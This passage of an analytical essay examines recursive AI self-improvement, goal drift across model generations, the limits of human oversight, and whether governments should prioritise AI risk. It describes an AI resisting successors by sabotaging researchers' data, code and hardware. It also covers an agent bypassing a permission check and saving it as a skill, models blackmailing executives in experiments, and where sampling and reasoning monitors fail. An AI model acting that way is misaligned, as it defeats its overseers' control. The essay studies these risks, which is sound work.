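4. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits this move. If T can prove the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P.
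5. A can therefore make the move only for actions that it could have proved safe by itself. If T allowed the move for every statement, it would allow it for "0 = 1", and T would then prove that 0 = 1.

So A cannot approve B on general grounds, even though B reasons exactly as A does. If A used a stronger system, with an added axiom that T is reliable, it could approve a successor that uses T. But that successor could in turn approve only one that uses a still weaker system, so the proof rules would get weaker with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

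Another approach replaces proof with probability. The researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch some results for agents that maximise expected utility. One concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. For every policy that includes rewriting itself, another produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting. If only outward behaviour affects the payoff, both policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

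An agent that makes all its decisions in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. When the agent decides one situation at a time, the proof relies on the assumption, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable", that its separate decisions fit together well. They add that such theorems are still far from offering much practical advice.

Unlike A and B, a trained model such as a language model has no fixed list of axioms and does not wait for a proof before it acts. The developers who approve its successor rely on tests, so Löb's theorem will not stop trained models from building successors. But tests sometimes miss faults, and even a small chance of missing one in each generation adds up over many generations.

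### Drift from one generation to the next

Suppose that each time the AI rewrites itself, the new version keeps the intended goal with probability 0.99. The chance that the goal is still intact after *n* rewrites is 0.99^*n*, which is 90 percent after 10 rewrites and 37 percent after 100. At two rewrites a year, 100 rewrites would take 50 years and people would have time to notice a problem, but at one a week they would take less than two years.

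The calculation assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the others and always the same, and that a lost goal never comes back. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance that the goal is intact after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Independent 1 percent risk each time, and no repair | 37 percent |
| One shared fault, 1 percent likely, that would ruin the first generation and all later ones | 99 percent |
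| Risk starts at 1 percent and halves each generation, as AI gets better at alignment | 98 percent |
| Risk starts at 1 percent and grows by a fiftieth each generation, as AI gets better at fooling tests | 4 percent |
| Independent 1 percent risk, but each later generation has a 10 percent chance of restoring a lost goal | 91 percent |

If developers reuse one training method and one set of tests, their systems may share a fault. Errors would then tend to occur together, so the usual outcome would be good, but a bad one would affect every system they had built. Much also depends on whether a fault can be repaired. Goal preservation could make repair less likely, because a capable AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent it.

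Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, compare drift to evolution. Updates introduce variations, tests select some of them, and later versions inherit the results. Their example is a coding agent that finishes a task by bypassing a permission check. If the agent keeps no record of the trick, the damage is limited to that task. If it saves the trick as a reusable skill and earns high scores with it, a later model trained on its work may learn the same shortcut, in which case deleting the saved skill would not remove the shortcut from that model.

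A test that rewards finished tasks without checking permissions will keep favouring shortcuts that bypass them. The damage can spread much further if the AI also rewrites the procedure for choosing which skills to keep, because a bad skill affects only the tasks that use it, while a procedure that no longer checks security can let in many bad skills.

Researchers have observed parts of this process separately. Hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model have survived later safety training, and models have passed on traits through training data that showed no sign of them. Gong and colleagues caution that such studies do not necessarily show risks building up through recursive self-improvement. Several descendants with the same fault might also have acquired it from a common cause rather than from one another.

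One recommendation is to give every version the same tests under the same conditions, and to track the whole sequence as well as each update. Suppose a developer accepts any update that raises the rate of permission violations by less than 0.2 percentage points. A hundred updates that each added 0.1 points would all pass, but together they would add 10 points. Comparing the latest version with the original would reveal the change.

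### More research than people can read

People could catch drift by checking each generation's work, if they could keep up with it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that ten thousand AI agents doing research, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would write about 10^12 tokens a day. It estimates that a thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 10^8 words a day, or one ten-thousandth as much. The number of agents and their speed are guesses, but even if the total is a hundred times too high, the agents would still write about a hundred times more than these people could read.

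Supervisors could check a random sample of the work instead of reading everything. If one in a hundred experiments contained sabotage, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one sabotaged experiment. Sampling works much less well against a single decisive change. A supervisor who reads a random ten-thousandth of the output has a one in ten thousand chance of seeing the line that alters the successor's goals.

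AI could summarise the work, but people would have to trust that AI, and building a trustworthy AI is the problem they are trying to solve. Lermen adds that people tend to stop checking an automated process once it has worked well for a while. Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps only if the model writes down what matters. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview mentioned about 1 percent of the time that it might be in a test, while probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29 percent of transcripts.

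Lermen also expects automation to speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, because capabilities are easier to score. The alignment agents that Chen and colleagues tested are only a partial counterexample, because each failure the agents reduced already had a score.

Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist who works on game theory, doubts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people should rely on AI to do all the alignment research. If they did, building that AI would be the last alignment work people ever did, and its mistakes could affect every later system. Conitzer accepts that some automated alignment would be better than none if companies go ahead anyway.

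Conitzer also thinks that researchers don't have a clear idea of what they are preparing for. Recursive self-improvement might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mostly through computers. It might produce AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. Or it might produce AI that understands the world through concepts people cannot grasp. Asking people to approve such an AI's plans might be like asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. People would also find it hard to tell whether the AI's original goal had survived, because the concepts they used to state it might no longer match anything in the AI's thinking.

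In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because the participants imagined different outcomes. People who disagree about what to expect will find it hard to agree on what to test, though this was one group at a safety event, not a survey of the field.

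### Whether an AI would want a successor

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the difficulty of alignment is an objection to the usual account of self-improvement. An AI able to build a more capable successor could see that the successor might have different goals and more power to pursue them, which is the same reason people have to fear superintelligence. If the AI could not align its successor, it would have good reason not to build one.

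Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI may be unable to give its successor its own goal. In his example, developers train an AI to make paper clips by rewarding it for each one. It learns to bend metal into clips and comes to value the bending itself. It then trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The first AI would see the successor as a rival, even though the developers would see it as an improvement. The first AI could copy the reward formula but not the goal it had learned, because that goal is spread through weights that nobody can yet interpret.

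An exact copy of an AI would have the same goal, but it might not help the original achieve it. If the AI wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, each copy wants the same for itself and competes for the metal. An AI that edited itself couldn't count on undoing a bad change either, because, as Salib points out, once its goals had changed, it would want to keep the new ones.

Salib expects AI to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve itself, and only later be able to align the improved version. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI gains these abilities in the same order, it would choose to stop at roughly human level until it had solved alignment, which would give people a chance to solve it first.

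This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would retrain itself as soon as it could. It applies less strongly to scaffold edits, which don't change the weights, and Salib also treats faster hardware as a fairly low-risk way for an AI to improve.

The objection also applies only to an AI that thinks about its future. An AI that cares only about finishing its present task has little to lose from a successor. Salib accepts that people might use AI with no awareness of its own goals to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger. Acting as an ordinary user, Conitzer asked a current AI to train a small language model from scratch and then improve it, and the AI readily did both. The small model was far weaker than the AI that made it and posed no threat to it, so the test is weak evidence of how an AI would treat a superior successor.

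An AI that sees the danger may still have orders to proceed. Companies now decide whether to train a new model, and if one model declined to help, they could retrain it or use another. To stop them, AI systems would have to work against their developers. Salib imagines the systems corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code and damaging their hardware. This sabotage might delay superintelligence, but people would already have lost control of the AI systems responsible.

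Even if 99 AI systems out of 100 refused to build successors, the hundredth could still start an intelligence explosion. Salib replies that AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because there would be few of them at first, some might be exact copies, and they could show one another their code. But Salib's own argument assumes that their goals would be hidden in weights that none of them could interpret, so showing code would reveal little about those goals.

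Conitzer analyses a similar choice as a game between two players, such as companies or countries, and the same reasoning could apply to AI systems. A player who starts recursive self-improvement gains 1, and each start does expected damage *r* to both players. The payoffs are:

| | Other player starts | Other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| You hold back | −*r* | 0 |

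Starting changes your payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. If *r* is 0.75, both players start and each gets −0.5, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. If *r* is above 1, neither has a reason to start.

The result changes if the damage does not add up, for example because one start is enough to cause the whole catastrophe. With *r* at 1.5, a player who starts gets −0.5 whatever the other does. A player who holds back gets −1.5 if the other starts and 0 if the other also holds back. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well do the same. Similarly, an AI that feared its successor could still have reason to build one if it expected someone else to build a superintelligence.

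## Why the risk was thought to be a matter for government

A developer that fears recursive self-improvement may still start it if it expects a rival to do so. This is one reason for premise 5, that developers and markets will not guard sufficiently against the danger and that governments must start acting before the danger is obvious.

### The texts that made the case

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments do too little about unlikely disasters that could kill much of humanity. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a post by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of AI, collects the book's passages on the subject. Posner thought that robots more intelligent than humans might arrive within decades and might have as little regard for people as people have for chimpanzees, a view close to premise 4.

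But Posner never applied his economic analysis to AI. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a long review of Posner's book, that Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades more science. Posner instead analysed asteroid impacts, an accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Peter (2005) complained in *Catastrophe*, a review on an investor's blog, that AI deserved more attention.

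Ten years later, *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) applied similar reasoning to AGI. This policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford has seven authors and also covers engineered diseases, geoengineering and home manufacturing of weapons. Two of the seven, Beckstead and Ord, made a more cautious version of the case that year in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter in the evidence volume of the annual report by the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser. The volume states that its contents are not government policy. The brief and the chapter share authors and many sentences, so they amount to one argument.

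### Who pays for safety

Protection against a global catastrophe is a global public good because it reaches everyone, whether or not they paid for it. If a safety measure costs $1 billion and brings the world $10 billion in expected benefits, a country that receives 4 percent of the benefits gains only $400 million. It would therefore rather someone else paid, and so would every smaller country. As a result, Posner says in The Jerusalem Post's *Panic & predictability* (2006), poorer countries wait for richer ones to act, and richer ones hold back because they don't want to reward the waiting.

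Companies have some reason to be careful, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. For ordinary faults this may be enough, since customers will abandon an AI that deletes their files. But a company cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion risks $200 trillion of damage, it bears at most half a percent of the loss. The Future of Humanity Institute suggested requiring research institutes in dangerous fields to insure against catastrophic accidents. This would make them pay for some of the risk in advance, but not all of it, because no insurer could cover a loss of $200 trillion.

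Regulation could close more of the gap, but its costs fall on a few companies while its benefits are spread over everyone. A testing rule, for example, might cost five companies $1 billion a year each and be worth $2 a year to each of 8 billion people. The benefits would be more than three times the costs, yet each company would have good reason to spend millions lobbying against the rule, and hardly anyone would write a letter defending it for the sake of $2. People also wouldn't see the disaster the rule prevented.

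Lobbying is a sound reason to expect too little regulation, but it can also produce the wrong regulation. A large developer might support an expensive rule because its smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. Anyone who accepts the argument about lobbying should therefore examine who supports a rule as well as who opposes it.

### No past disaster to learn from

Beckstead and Ord use humanity's long survival to show that natural extinction is unlikely. People have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of natural extinction had been 1 in 500 per century, they would have had less than a 2 percent chance of lasting this long. The same argument can't be made about AI, because people have never lived alongside a superintelligence.

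Governments usually tighten safety rules after an accident, but an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so. The Future of Humanity Institute adds that markets can put a price on an unprecedented risk even if only a few speculators take it seriously, but providing a public good requires governments to agree on how much the risk matters, which is much harder.

Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005) reports a talk in which Posner blamed some of the neglect on "imagination cost", the difficulty of taking unfamiliar dangers seriously. He thought such hazards were "too weird for most people to take seriously" until they saw the results. Officials also have so much to attend to that they ignore any risk below a certain threshold. At the time, NASA spent $4 million of its budget of more than $10 billion on mapping dangerous asteroids.

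The official US procedure for weighing costs and benefits has a similar gap. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) points out that the White House office in charge of it reviews the rules that agencies propose, but not their decisions to propose nothing. An agency would therefore have to justify a rule on AI to that office, but not a decision to go without one.

Governments had more evidence about AI risk in 2026 than in 2014. Models had blackmailed fictional executives in experiments, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Such incidents are a good reason to monitor AI and can show which safeguards fail, but not whether a fix that works on a model people can switch off would also work on one they can't.

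### Short terms and future people

The Dish's *The Politics Of Unlikely Disasters* (2011) quotes an example from Posner about a catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening each year and a politician who looks five years ahead. The chance that it happens within those five years is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percent. A politician who does nothing therefore has a 95 percent chance of getting away with it, and can spend the money on services that voters notice immediately. If every successor makes the same choice, the chance of catastrophe over a century is 63 percent.

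Future generations would gain a great deal from prevention but have no vote, which helps to explain why governments neglect the risk. The Future of Humanity Institute quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who estimated that about 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts as long as a successful species typically does. The interests of these future people are more controversial as a reason for governments to act.

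Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think democratic governments can't base their policy on the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. Many voters don't believe this, and anyone who does could use it to justify imposing extreme sacrifices on the living for a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction. They argue that governments don't need the premise, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to spend much more on prevention. This argument is especially strong for AI because, if AGI arrives within a few years, as some forecasters now expect, nearly everyone it could kill is alive today.

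### Too little time to react

The Future of Humanity Institute used nuclear weapons as an example of how quickly a technology can develop. The United States bombed Hiroshima only six years after Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible. If AI improved as quickly, a government that waited for clear evidence could run out of time. If a treaty takes eight years to negotiate and enforce, but the danger becomes plain only two years before it arrives, negotiations must begin six years before anyone can be sure they are needed.

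Posner saw less urgency. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of his book, he took modest comfort that the risk would be greater several decades later, which left time to prepare, but he added that "we must begin".

The drawback of starting early is that nobody yet knows exactly what to prevent. The Future of Humanity Institute admitted that many of the risks were too poorly understood for anyone to be confident in measures against a specific outcome. Most of its immediate proposals would improve knowledge or prepare institutions. They included adding the risks to national risk registers, commissioning an independent review like the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, and giving scientists an anonymous way to report safety concerns. The argument from speed therefore supports the weak conclusion much more directly than the strong one.

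### Competition between developers

Shulman and Thornley warn that companies and nations racing to build AGI may cut corners. Suppose two companies are equally likely to be first, and the winner will earn $1 trillion. If one of them spends six more months on testing, the chance that its system causes a catastrophe falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, but its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost the company everything it owns, which is also worth $1 trillion. The extra testing then reduces its expected losses by $10 billion and its expected earnings by $400 billion.

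If a government made both companies test for six months, each would still have an even chance of winning, and the danger would halve. Both might welcome a rule that neither would adopt alone. This is a better argument for government action than the claim that developers are reckless, because it holds even if everyone in both companies is worried about the danger.

Competition also gives too much influence to the most optimistic developer. Suppose ten developers could each release a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

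A government can impose a testing rule only on companies within its jurisdiction. If their main rival is abroad, those companies can fairly object that the rule would give it the lead. Cadets and staff at West Point gave Chalmers much the same reason for expecting the United States not to hold back on developing AI.

### What protection would be worth

The Future of Humanity Institute estimated the value of preventing technological catastrophe in four steps:

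1. World output was about $70 trillion a year. With no further growth and a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes each year's output count for about 3 percent less than the year before, all future output is worth 70 / 0.03, or more than $2,000 trillion today.
2. A catastrophe destroys a tenth of the value of civilisation, so it costs about $200 trillion.
3. The chance of one is 10 percent over the century, or about 0.1 percent each year.
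4. The expected loss is therefore 0.001 × $200 trillion, or $200 billion a year.

The result is the value of removing all the risk from every technology, which no policy could do. The 10 percent figure came from people at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, who were probably more worried than most. If AI accounts for a tenth of the risk, its share of the expected loss is $20 billion a year. A policy that removed 1 percent of that would be worth $200 million a year.

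That is twice the cost of a $100 million monitoring office. But a $100 billion programme of rules and treaties would not be worth its cost even if it removed all the risk from AI. The table shows how the $200 million changes when only one assumption changes.

| Changed assumption | Value of the policy per year |
|---|---|
| None | $200 million |
| Discount rate of 1 percent | $700 million |
| Discount rate of 7 percent | $100 million |
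| The catastrophe destroys everything | $2 billion |
| AI accounts for half of the risk | $1 billion |
| The policy removes 0.01 percent of AI's share | $2 million |

Shulman and Thornley count deaths instead of lost output. They use Ord's 2020 estimates for the next hundred years, which give a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85 percent in a decade. If such a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of 9 billion people, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

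For AI alone, the same steps give a chance of about 0.6 percent per decade. A policy that cut this risk by a hundredth would save about 20,000 American lives in expectation over a decade. At $7 million a life, the figure Posner used for Americans, the policy would be worth about $14 billion a year to the United States alone, 70 times the earlier figure for the whole world. A $100 billion programme that cut the risk by a tenth would now be worth $140 billion a year and would pass the test.

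The two results differ mainly because Ord puts the risk from AI at 10 percent in a century, while the earlier calculation uses only 1 percent. The second calculation also assumes that most people die, which is doubtful because an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense could leave people alive but permanently without power. The weak conclusion holds with either set of numbers, provided monitoring noticeably reduces the risk, but the strong conclusion depends on which estimate of the risk is more accurate.

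### Arguing from disagreement among experts

Experts have long disagreed about the danger. In a poll of British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Beckstead and Ord based their case on a more recent disagreement.

One side was a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up in 2008, whose members included well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell (AAAI, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*). *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel members who studied these questions wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely.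 But they also saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

The other side was a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, who later criticised the standard argument with Cannon. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked people to assume that it would exist some day, then to divide 100 percent among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give these results for the worst outcome:

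| Group | Replies | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18 percent |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 24 percent |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6 percent |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8 percent |
| All groups | 170 of 549 | 18 percent |

Beckstead and Ord used the most-cited authors' figure of 8 percent but wrongly described it as the median respondent's answer. It is a mean, which a few high answers can raise a great deal. If 26 of the 29 respondents had said 2 percent and the other three had said 60 percent, the mean would be 8 percent and the median 2 percent. Beckstead and Ord also dated the survey to 2012, but Müller and Bostrom drew up the list of most-cited authors in May 2013.

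The Future of Humanity Institute attributed a figure of 7 percent to leading AI researchers. The figure probably comes from pooling the survey's two technical groups, which gives about 7 percent, the same figure that Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports for technical researchers. If so, nearly half of the "leading" researchers were simply members of the Greek association.

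The people who replied may also have been unrepresentative of those asked. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the original replies were representative. Two came from the most-cited authors, who gave dates for human-level AI earlier than that group's mean and median. The third, from the philosophy conference, gave dates earlier than that group's mean but later than its median.

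Beckstead and Ord questioned the survey because AI researchers are experts at building AI, not at forecasting its effects on society, and past predictions about AI have a mixed record. They also criticised the AAAI panel for giving no reasons for its scepticism and for including nobody who was worried. They concluded only that when experts disagree like this, a government can't rule out a real risk, so it should investigate and include AI when it looks for long-term dangers.

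Suppose a minister thinks the sceptics and the worried researchers are equally likely to be right, and puts the risk at 0.1 percent if the sceptics are right and 8 percent if the worried researchers are. The minister's own estimate should be the average, about 4 percent. To get it below 1 percent, the minister would have to be almost 90 percent sure that the sceptics were right. But almost any danger is taken seriously by a few people with doctorates, so this reasoning needs some independent check that the danger is plausible.

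The sceptics have since lost ground. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman, the panel's co-chair, says that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. Because this figure is a median, a few alarmed people could not have produced it. But in an earlier survey, small changes in wording had shifted researchers' answers implausibly far, so the 5 percent figure shows that many researchers take the danger seriously but is a poor guide to its exact size.

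### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Beckstead and Ord write that "even an extremely small risk can carry an unacceptably large expected cost". Critics reply that such reasoning can justify anything. On Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, a scheme that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 500,000 lives in expectation. Nobody could detect an effect that small, so anyone with a good story could demand money ahead of hospitals. The same reasoning could also be used against the scheme, since someone could claim it had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction.

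Beckstead and Ord limit their claim to risks with enough scientific plausibility, but they don't say how much is enough. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today is a clearer limit. The scheme would then save eight lives in expectation, and a government could compare it with a road-safety project.

Posner tried a different limit, valuing each life at a hundredth of the usual figure when the chance of dying was below one in a million. Parson finds none of the reasons for this discount persuasive, and it produces strange results. In Posner's figures, an asteroid that killed everyone would cost $600 trillion, while a smaller and more likely one that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3,000 trillion.

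Estimates of the risk from AI are several percent, so the objection doesn't defeat the case for taking the risk seriously. The objection is much stronger against claims about what a particular policy would achieve, because nobody can show whether a new committee would remove a hundredth of the risk, a millionth or none.

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, shows that large stakes can also be a reason to build AGI. If an AGI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60 percent chance of dying out from something else without it, launching it might be the safer choice. A calculation that counts only the losses from AI leaves out the risks that AI could reduce. Baum thought in 2014 that nobody had to decide yet whether to launch an AGI, but that it was not too early to work out which ones would be safe.

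### Guesses and discounting

The probabilities in all these calculations are guesses, and the answer can depend entirely on them. Parson demonstrates this with Posner's analysis of a particle accelerator that had a very small chance of destroying the Earth. By Posner's figures, the project was worth $400 million before counting that risk. He put the risk at 1 in 10 million a year and its cost at $500 million, so the project was not worthwhile. Another published estimate put the upper limit of the risk at 1 in 500 million. At that limit, the cost fell to $10 million and the project was worthwhile.

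Posner partly avoided the problem by working backwards from what governments already spend. If a government spends *E* a year to prevent a loss *L*, it is acting as if the annual probability of that loss were about *E*/*L*. Spending $4 million a year on asteroids to prevent a $3,000 trillion loss implied an annual probability of about 1 in 750 million. The best estimate for an impact of that size was about 1 in 250,000, so spending looked far too low.

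The method works well for asteroids because astronomers can count them. Parson objects that the method ignores whether more spending would help. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however large the danger. The same objection applies to AI, because nobody knows how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk.

Shulman and Thornley reply that estimates often don't need to be accurate, as long as the risk is above some low value. A report that RAND published in October 2025 takes a related approach, asking what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. For a $100 million office that removes 1 percent of the risk of a $200 trillion loss, the lowest annual risk that justifies the cost is

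$100 million / (0.01 × $200 trillion) = 0.00005,

or about 0.5 percent over a century. Someone who thinks the true figure lies anywhere between 1 and 20 percent can support the office without settling on a number.

Discounting used to matter more than it does now. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited researchers' median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050. At 3 percent a year, a loss in 2050 counted for about a third as much in 2014 as an immediate one, which would cut the $200 million policy to about $70 million. A loss ten years away counts for about three-quarters as much as an immediate one. If AGI is only a few years away, the choice of discount rate has little effect on how much to spend on preventing the catastrophe, though it still affects how much the lost future is worth.

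### Governments that fail or race

A libertarian review of Posner's book in Mises Daily objects that he offers a state solution to every danger, and calls the state the greatest catastrophe. Posner's own explanations for the neglect of unlikely disasters support a milder objection. They are mostly about officials, who serve short terms and have little attention to spare. If these explanations are right, governments may handle the risk badly even when markets handle it worse.

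The usual reply is that governments can do things no company can, such as tax everyone to pay for a public good or impose rules on all competitors at once. That is true, but they may not use these powers well. Controlling dangerous research may also require secrecy and limits on freedom. Parson accepted that bioterrorism might justify some of both but was deeply sceptical about whom to trust with such decisions. Monitoring AI requires much less power than licensing or banning it, so this objection again weakens the strong conclusion most.

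Governments may also join the race to build AGI. The Future of Humanity Institute warned that AGI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. It meant this as a reason for caution, but a defence minister could read it as a reason to build AGI first. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had a similar effect when it helped start the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

The institute suggested that a member country propose United Nations guidance on transparency about dangerous new technologies, so that states would have less reason to fear a rival's secret project. Transparency could slow a race driven by mistaken fears, as long as states can check what they are told. It would help less if a rival really were close to AGI. The institute also noted that, for some threats, a single country that refused to cooperate could cause severe problems.

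## The objections to making it a priority

Many people who think AI could become dangerous still reject the conclusion that governments should rank the danger among their top priorities. Some think the danger is too distant. Others think that acting on it would cost too much or help the wrong people. The American government took a similar position ten years ago.

### The White House position in 2016

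The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016, near the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The Council expected no AGI "for at least decades", and the report's covering letter said AGI was very unlikely within 20 years. The report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether the fears were right or wrong.

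The Council thought it prudent to give some attention to harmful superintelligence. It recommended research on longer-term capabilities and on how to manage the challenges they would bring, and it wanted the government to monitor AI developments abroad. This comes close to the weak conclusion. The Council rejected only the strong one, writing that such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

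The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) drew 161 public responses. The sceptics among the respondents had quite different reasons. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, and that successes such as AlphaGo had created a false impression of general intelligence. Yet it also called for urgent research on AI safety and suggested that some settings might need limits on how fast and how widely machines make decisions. The artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the world's largest computing society, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. It worried that exaggerated beliefs about AI would lead to careless use, then disappointment, then a backlash against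 research.

The Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, advised officials to avoid doomsday talk and to intervene only when the prospect of harm became realistic enough. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient. The Chamber misunderstood the argument, since an AI could be indifferent to people without being conscious.

Other respondents disagreed with the sceptics. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes Manuel Beltran of Boeing, who thought narrow AI should go ahead unimpeded but said an AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, warned against leaving the issue to another generation because it seemed too hard or too much like science fiction.

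### Whether the policies would be the same

One way to test the Council's claim is to list some possible measures and ask what reasons there are for each.

| Reason for acting | Measures |
|---|---|
| Present harms alone | Checking hiring and parole software for bias; retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI; protecting personal data |
| Both present harms and superintelligence | Testing models for hacking ability; reporting serious incidents; research on making AI reliable; better cybersecurity |
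| Superintelligence alone | Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research; looking for hidden goals in models; requiring human approval before AI trains its successor; planning how to halt a training run |

The middle row is long and includes much of what the Council recommended. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds another reason for overlap: today's AI can make other existential risks worse, for example through disinformation that could make a nuclear crisis harder to defuse. But the bottom row also has entries, so "almost exactly the same" is too strong. That description was closer to the truth in 2016, when no AI was speeding up AI research and there was nothing to measure.

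Even where both reasons support a measure, they may support very different amounts of it. Suppose basic testing of new models costs $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of ordinary harm, while thorough testing costs $500 million and prevents $80 million. A government that considers only ordinary harm will choose basic testing. But by the Future of Humanity Institute's figures, AI accounts for $20 billion a year of the expected loss from catastrophe. If thorough testing removes 5 percent of that, it brings another $1 billion in benefits, so a government that also considers catastrophe will choose it and spend 50 times as much.

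In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) complained that the Council's low expectations of AI, which it compared to mobile computing, had led to weak recommendations about transparency. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system.

A later version of the "same policies" argument is that AI becomes dangerous only when people are careless, greedy or malicious. On this view, governments already have good reasons to guard against these weaknesses, so they need not study superintelligence as well. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that someone has to study the extreme scenarios to learn which weaknesses matter most in them. For example, ordinary safety work might never reveal that engineers were approving an AI's successor after reading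 only the AI's summary of the changes. Defenders of the argument could answer that this is human carelessness too. But if every possible disaster counts as human carelessness, advice to prevent carelessness is too vague for a government to act on.

### How the forecast of decades has fared

The 20 years in the Council's covering letter run until October 2036, so the forecast could still come true. As of December 2026, no AI can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, and even the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The Council also pointed out that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took them 40.

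Its confidence was still hard to defend at the time, because its own sources were less confident. A footnote to the claim about "decades" gives a range of expert opinion that starts in 2030, only 14 years away when the Council wrote. Elsewhere the Council cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Someone who gave exactly 50 percent, and spread the chance evenly over the years from 2016, would have put it at

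1 − 0.5^(20/24) ≈ 0.44,

or 44 percent, by 2036. Few people would call that "very unlikely".

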